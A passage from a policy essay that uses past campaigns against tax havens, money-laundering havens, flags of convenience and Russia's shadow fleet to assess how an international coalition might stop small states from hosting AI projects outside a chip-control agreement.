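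Sharman, Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson tested whether firms that set up companies follow international standards, which require them to check the real owner's identity. Posing as customers, they e-mailed thousands of these firms in more than 180 countries and asked for a company whose owner would stay hidden. Nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper documents, and about a fifth asked for none. Firms in the well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries, including the United States. Nershi describes similar experiments with banks, in which wealthy countries again had some of the worst compliance.

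Outside pressure may have changed practice in the havens as well as their laws, while countries too powerful to blacklist let their own firms ignore the same standards. An AI agreement led by the United States and China could have the same weakness. Small states would face close scrutiny while the two leaders judged each other, and each could overlook the other's lapses in return for similar treatment.

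Poor countries often lack the means to comply. According to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*, the FATF's president said in October 2026 that 84 percent of the assessed outcomes in the least developed countries showed low effectiveness. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, find that a country's wealth and size largely determine how well it complies, probably because much of the cost is fixed. A country with three banks needs a financial intelligence unit just as one with three hundred does. Inspecting AI chips would be simpler, since a poor state may have only a few data centres and foreign inspectors could do most of the work. The coalition would still have to judge whether a government that failed to find hidden chips was unable or unwilling to find them.

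### The first campaign against tax havens

The campaign against tax havens began in 2000, when the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, named 35 jurisdictions as tax havens and threatened "defensive measures" against those that refused to reform. It wanted them to share information about foreigners' money and to stop offering foreigners tax breaks that they denied to local businesses. The havens replied that Switzerland and Luxembourg, both OECD members, also offered financial secrecy. The OECD did not carry out its threats.

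In 2001 the US Treasury Secretary, Paul O'Neill, withdrew American support for much of the OECD's campaign against tax havens because he did not want the OECD to tell countries what taxes to charge. The OECD narrowed its demands to sharing information on request. By 2009 every listed haven had promised to do so and had been removed from the list. But a tax authority usually had to identify a suspect before it could request information, so these promises posed little risk to most tax evaders.

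After the financial crisis, the G20 countries threatened havens again. To stay off a new blacklist in 2009, a haven had to sign at least twelve agreements to share tax information. Some reached twelve partly by signing with one another, or with places such as Greenland and the Faroe Islands, whose residents had little money to hide.

The economists Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman found that when a haven signed an agreement with a country, bank deposits held there by that country's residents fell by about 11 percent. Most of the money that left moved to havens with fewer agreements instead of going home, so the campaign helped the least cooperative havens. If an AI coalition persuaded most small states to turn developers away, the remaining states might likewise be able to charge higher fees.

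### Automatic reporting

The United States adopted a stronger method in 2010 with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act. Foreign banks had to report accounts held by Americans or lose 30 percent of certain payments from the United States. Few large banks could do without American investments, so most agreed to report, and their governments changed secrecy laws to let them. The United States did not have to prove that any particular bank was hiding tax evaders.

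Other countries built a similar system, the Common Reporting Standard, and began exchanging data in 2017. More than 100 jurisdictions now take part, including nearly all the classic havens. Each year, banks report accounts held by foreigners to their local tax authority, which passes the details to the owners' home countries. Moving money to a different haven no longer helps much to hide it if that haven reports too.

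The EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris, estimates that households held offshore wealth equal to about a tenth of world output in both 2013 and 2022. Nearly all of it went untaxed in 2013, but only about a quarter did by 2022. Estimates of hidden wealth are rough, but the drop is large. The system still has gaps, because the United States has not joined the Common Reporting Standard and people can put money into property, which the standard does not fully cover.

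Automatic reporting achieved much more than the earlier blacklists. A coalition could apply the same approach to AI by requiring every chip seller and cloud provider to report regularly on its customers, rather than asking a haven about a suspicious data centre. But financial reporting relies on the records that banks keep of their accounts, and these reports could miss people who already own chips, because they don't need an account with anyone.

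### A tax that others can collect

The global minimum tax goes further by removing much of the benefit of having a low tax rate. In 2021 more than 130 jurisdictions agreed that multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 percent tax in each country where they earn profits. Ignoring some deductions, the extra tax is:

top-up tax = (15% − tax rate already paid) × profit

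Suppose a company earns €100 million in a haven and pays 2 percent there. The top-up tax is 13 percent, or €13 million, and the rules decide who may collect it:

1. The haven itself may collect the €13 million through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it does not, the country where the parent company has its headquarters may.
3. If that country does not either, other countries where the company operates may share the amount according to how many employees and how much physical property it has in each.

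As long as some country applies the rules, the company pays the €13 million anyway. The haven cannot attract the company by forgoing the tax, because another government would collect it. Bermuda introduced a 15 percent corporate income tax for large multinationals in 2025, and Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man adopted the 15 percent minimum that year. More than fifty jurisdictions have enacted some form of the minimum tax.

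This arrangement largely avoids Barrett's problem that punishments are costly to carry out, because the country that enforces the rule receives the money. It also doesn't require anyone to judge whether the haven has behaved badly.

In January 2026 the United States won an exemption. The participating countries agreed that groups with American parent companies would not have to pay top-up taxes under the second and third steps, on the grounds that the United States has its own minimum taxes. Havens can still collect the domestic tax from these companies. But if a haven doesn't, other countries can no longer collect the money under those steps, so a haven with mainly American customers has less reason to keep its tax.

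It is too early to measure the effects of the minimum tax well. Before the exemption, the OECD projected that the tax would raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year and reduce the amount of profit taxed below 15 percent by about 80 percent. Those are model estimates, and some companies will find ways around the rules. The clearest effect observed so far is that islands that had taxed no corporate profits now tax some.

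### Inspecting ships with lax flags

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it, and that country is mainly responsible for its safety. Many owners choose a flag of convenience, registering their ships in a country they have little real connection to, usually to save money or avoid strict rules. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register nearly half of the world's shipping by tonnage.

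In 1978 the Amoco Cadiz, a Liberian-flagged tanker, broke up off the coast of France and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed in the Paris Memorandum to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships in port. A country has authority over a ship in its port, whatever flag the ship flies. Inspectors can detain a ship with serious faults until its owner repairs them, and they can ban a ship that they repeatedly detain.

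Treaties on ship safety and pollution extend this power to ships from states that have not joined. They require each party to give these ships "no more favourable treatment" than ships from parties. A shipowner therefore gains nothing in those ports by choosing the flag of a non-party. The rule respects Article 34 of the Vienna Convention because it places no obligation on the non-party itself, but the non-party's ships must meet the standard to trade there.

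The Paris Memorandum also publishes white, grey and black lists of flags, based on how often inspectors detain their ships. Ships under poorly rated flags face more inspections, which gives their owners a reason to switch flags. If a tanker earns $30,000 a day, a ten-day detention would cost its owner $300,000, which could easily exceed the savings from a cheap registry. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have kept good ratings and compete for customers partly on quality.

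Inspectors in European and Canadian ports detained ships in nearly one in ten inspections in 2000 but only about one in 25 in the early 2020s. The fall could reflect better ships or changes in the inspection rules over that period. Since 2011, however, inspectors have concentrated more on risky ships, which should have raised the rate if ships had not improved. Old and poorly maintained ships can also move to routes where inspections are lax, so these figures may make the world's fleet look safer than it is.

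### The shadow fleet

Russia's oil trade has shown how far this kind of control reaches. In December 2022 the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia forbade their companies to ship or insure Russian crude oil sold for more than $60 a barrel. They seemed to have strong control over the trade, because a group of mainly Western-based insurers covered about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

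Traders responded by assembling a "shadow fleet" of hundreds of ageing tankers with hidden owners and insurance from outside the group. European shipowners sold them many of these ships at good prices. The new owners registered the tankers in places such as Gabon and the Comoros, and when a registry expelled a ship, they often registered it elsewhere or sailed it under a false flag. By 2024 these tankers carried most of Russia's seaborne crude. The European Union had sanctioned nearly 600 ships by the end of 2025.

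Sanctions still made the trade more expensive, and some listed tankers lay idle for months. But a tanker that loads in Russia and unloads in India or China never needs to enter a European port. Inspectors have less authority at sea than in port, and a powerful patron can intervene. In May 2025, when Estonia tried to check a tanker sailing without a valid flag, a Russian fighter aircraft entered Estonian airspace.

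The AI equivalent would be a haven that bought chips from one non-party and sold its services to another. This would be realistic only if China stayed outside the agreement. The sale of old tankers also supports the MIRI draft's rule that inspectors must certify the destruction of surplus chips.

### Conditions for success

In the more successful campaigns, a few countries or companies controlled something the haven's customers needed, and private firms did much of the enforcement. Outsiders could also apply a test without the haven's cooperation and take away what the haven or its customers gained.

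| Campaign | What customers needed | Who enforced | The outsiders' test | What outsiders could take away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell banks | Payments through large international banks | Banks, to avoid fines | Whether the country licensed banks with no real presence | The value of a banking licence |
| Hidden accounts | American investments and access to major financial centres | Banks, to avoid penalties | Whether the bank reported its foreign customers | Secrecy |
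| Low-taxed profits | Headquarters and operations in larger countries | Tax authorities, which kept the money | The rate of tax a company paid in each country | The tax saving |
| Unsafe ships | Ports, insurance and cargo | Inspectors, insurers and charterers | The condition of the ship in port | The saving from poor maintenance |

AI chips meet the first condition at least as well as dollar payments do, if the United States and China both join. But cutting off Nauru's shell banks ended their business because a bank needs its foreign accounts every day. A data centre that could no longer buy chips would stop growing, but it could run for years on the ones it already had. Rented computing power is more like a bank account, because the provider can cut it off at any time.

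Private firms could also do much of the enforcement for AI. Large banks stop serving a microstate when the business is not worth the risk, and a major chipmaker might refuse a small order from a suspicious buyer for the same reason. A thousand H100s would bring in about $31 million, which is little to Nvidia but a lot to a small reseller. Fines would therefore have to apply to resellers and exceed the profit from a sale multiplied by the odds of escaping detection. If a reseller made $5 million from an illegal sale and had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $45 million to make such sales unprofitable on average. Many small companies could not pay that, so the coalition would also need criminal penalties or a rule requiring chipmakers to supervise their resellers.

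The test is the hardest part to reproduce. Foreign inspectors can board a dangerous ship when it eventually visits a port, and a company publishes accounts, but a data centre stays where it is, and inspectors can't tell from a finished model where it was trained. A coalition could instead test the state, much as the FATF can list a country for inadequate supervision without first identifying a particular criminal. It could compare a country's known chip imports with the chips its government can show to inspectors, and treat a large unexplained difference as a failure. This comparison would work badly for smuggled chips, which don't appear in import records.

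It would also be difficult to take away the gain from staying outside the agreement. Members could copy the minimum tax by charging a levy on AI services from non-party companies equal to the compliance costs those companies had avoided. If compliance added 8 percent to a member company's costs, for example, a levy of about that size would remove the outsider's price advantage, and members would keep the revenue. The levy would probably provoke less retaliation than a ban on AI services, but neither would work against a developer who sells nothing to members.

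### When one haven is enough

Money laundering, tax evasion and unsafe shipping do harm roughly in proportion to their scale, so governments can reasonably call a campaign a success if it halves the money that passes through havens. Protection against a dangerous AI project may instead be a weakest-link good, meaning that one uncooperative haven could undo the work done in all the others.

Suppose thirty small jurisdictions could host a dangerous project, and each has a 95 percent chance of refusing it. That would be a remarkable achievement in finance, but if their decisions are independent, the chance that all thirty refuse is only 21 percent. Even at 99 percent each, it is 74 percent. Developers would make matters worse by searching for a jurisdiction that would accept them, as depositors did when they moved their money to havens with fewer tax agreements.

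The record of financial havens probably understates how well pressure would work against data-centre hosting, because data centres are harder to move. A shell bank can move to another country with little more than paperwork, but ten thousand chips need a building, several megawatts of power and a way past export controls. Financial havens are probably a more accurate guide to secret company registration or a small research group with laptops.

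The greater difficulty may be that pressure takes too long to work. Almost four years passed between the call for countermeasures against Nauru and its delisting. In that time, a thousand H100s could complete more than a hundred training runs at the MIRI draft's limit.
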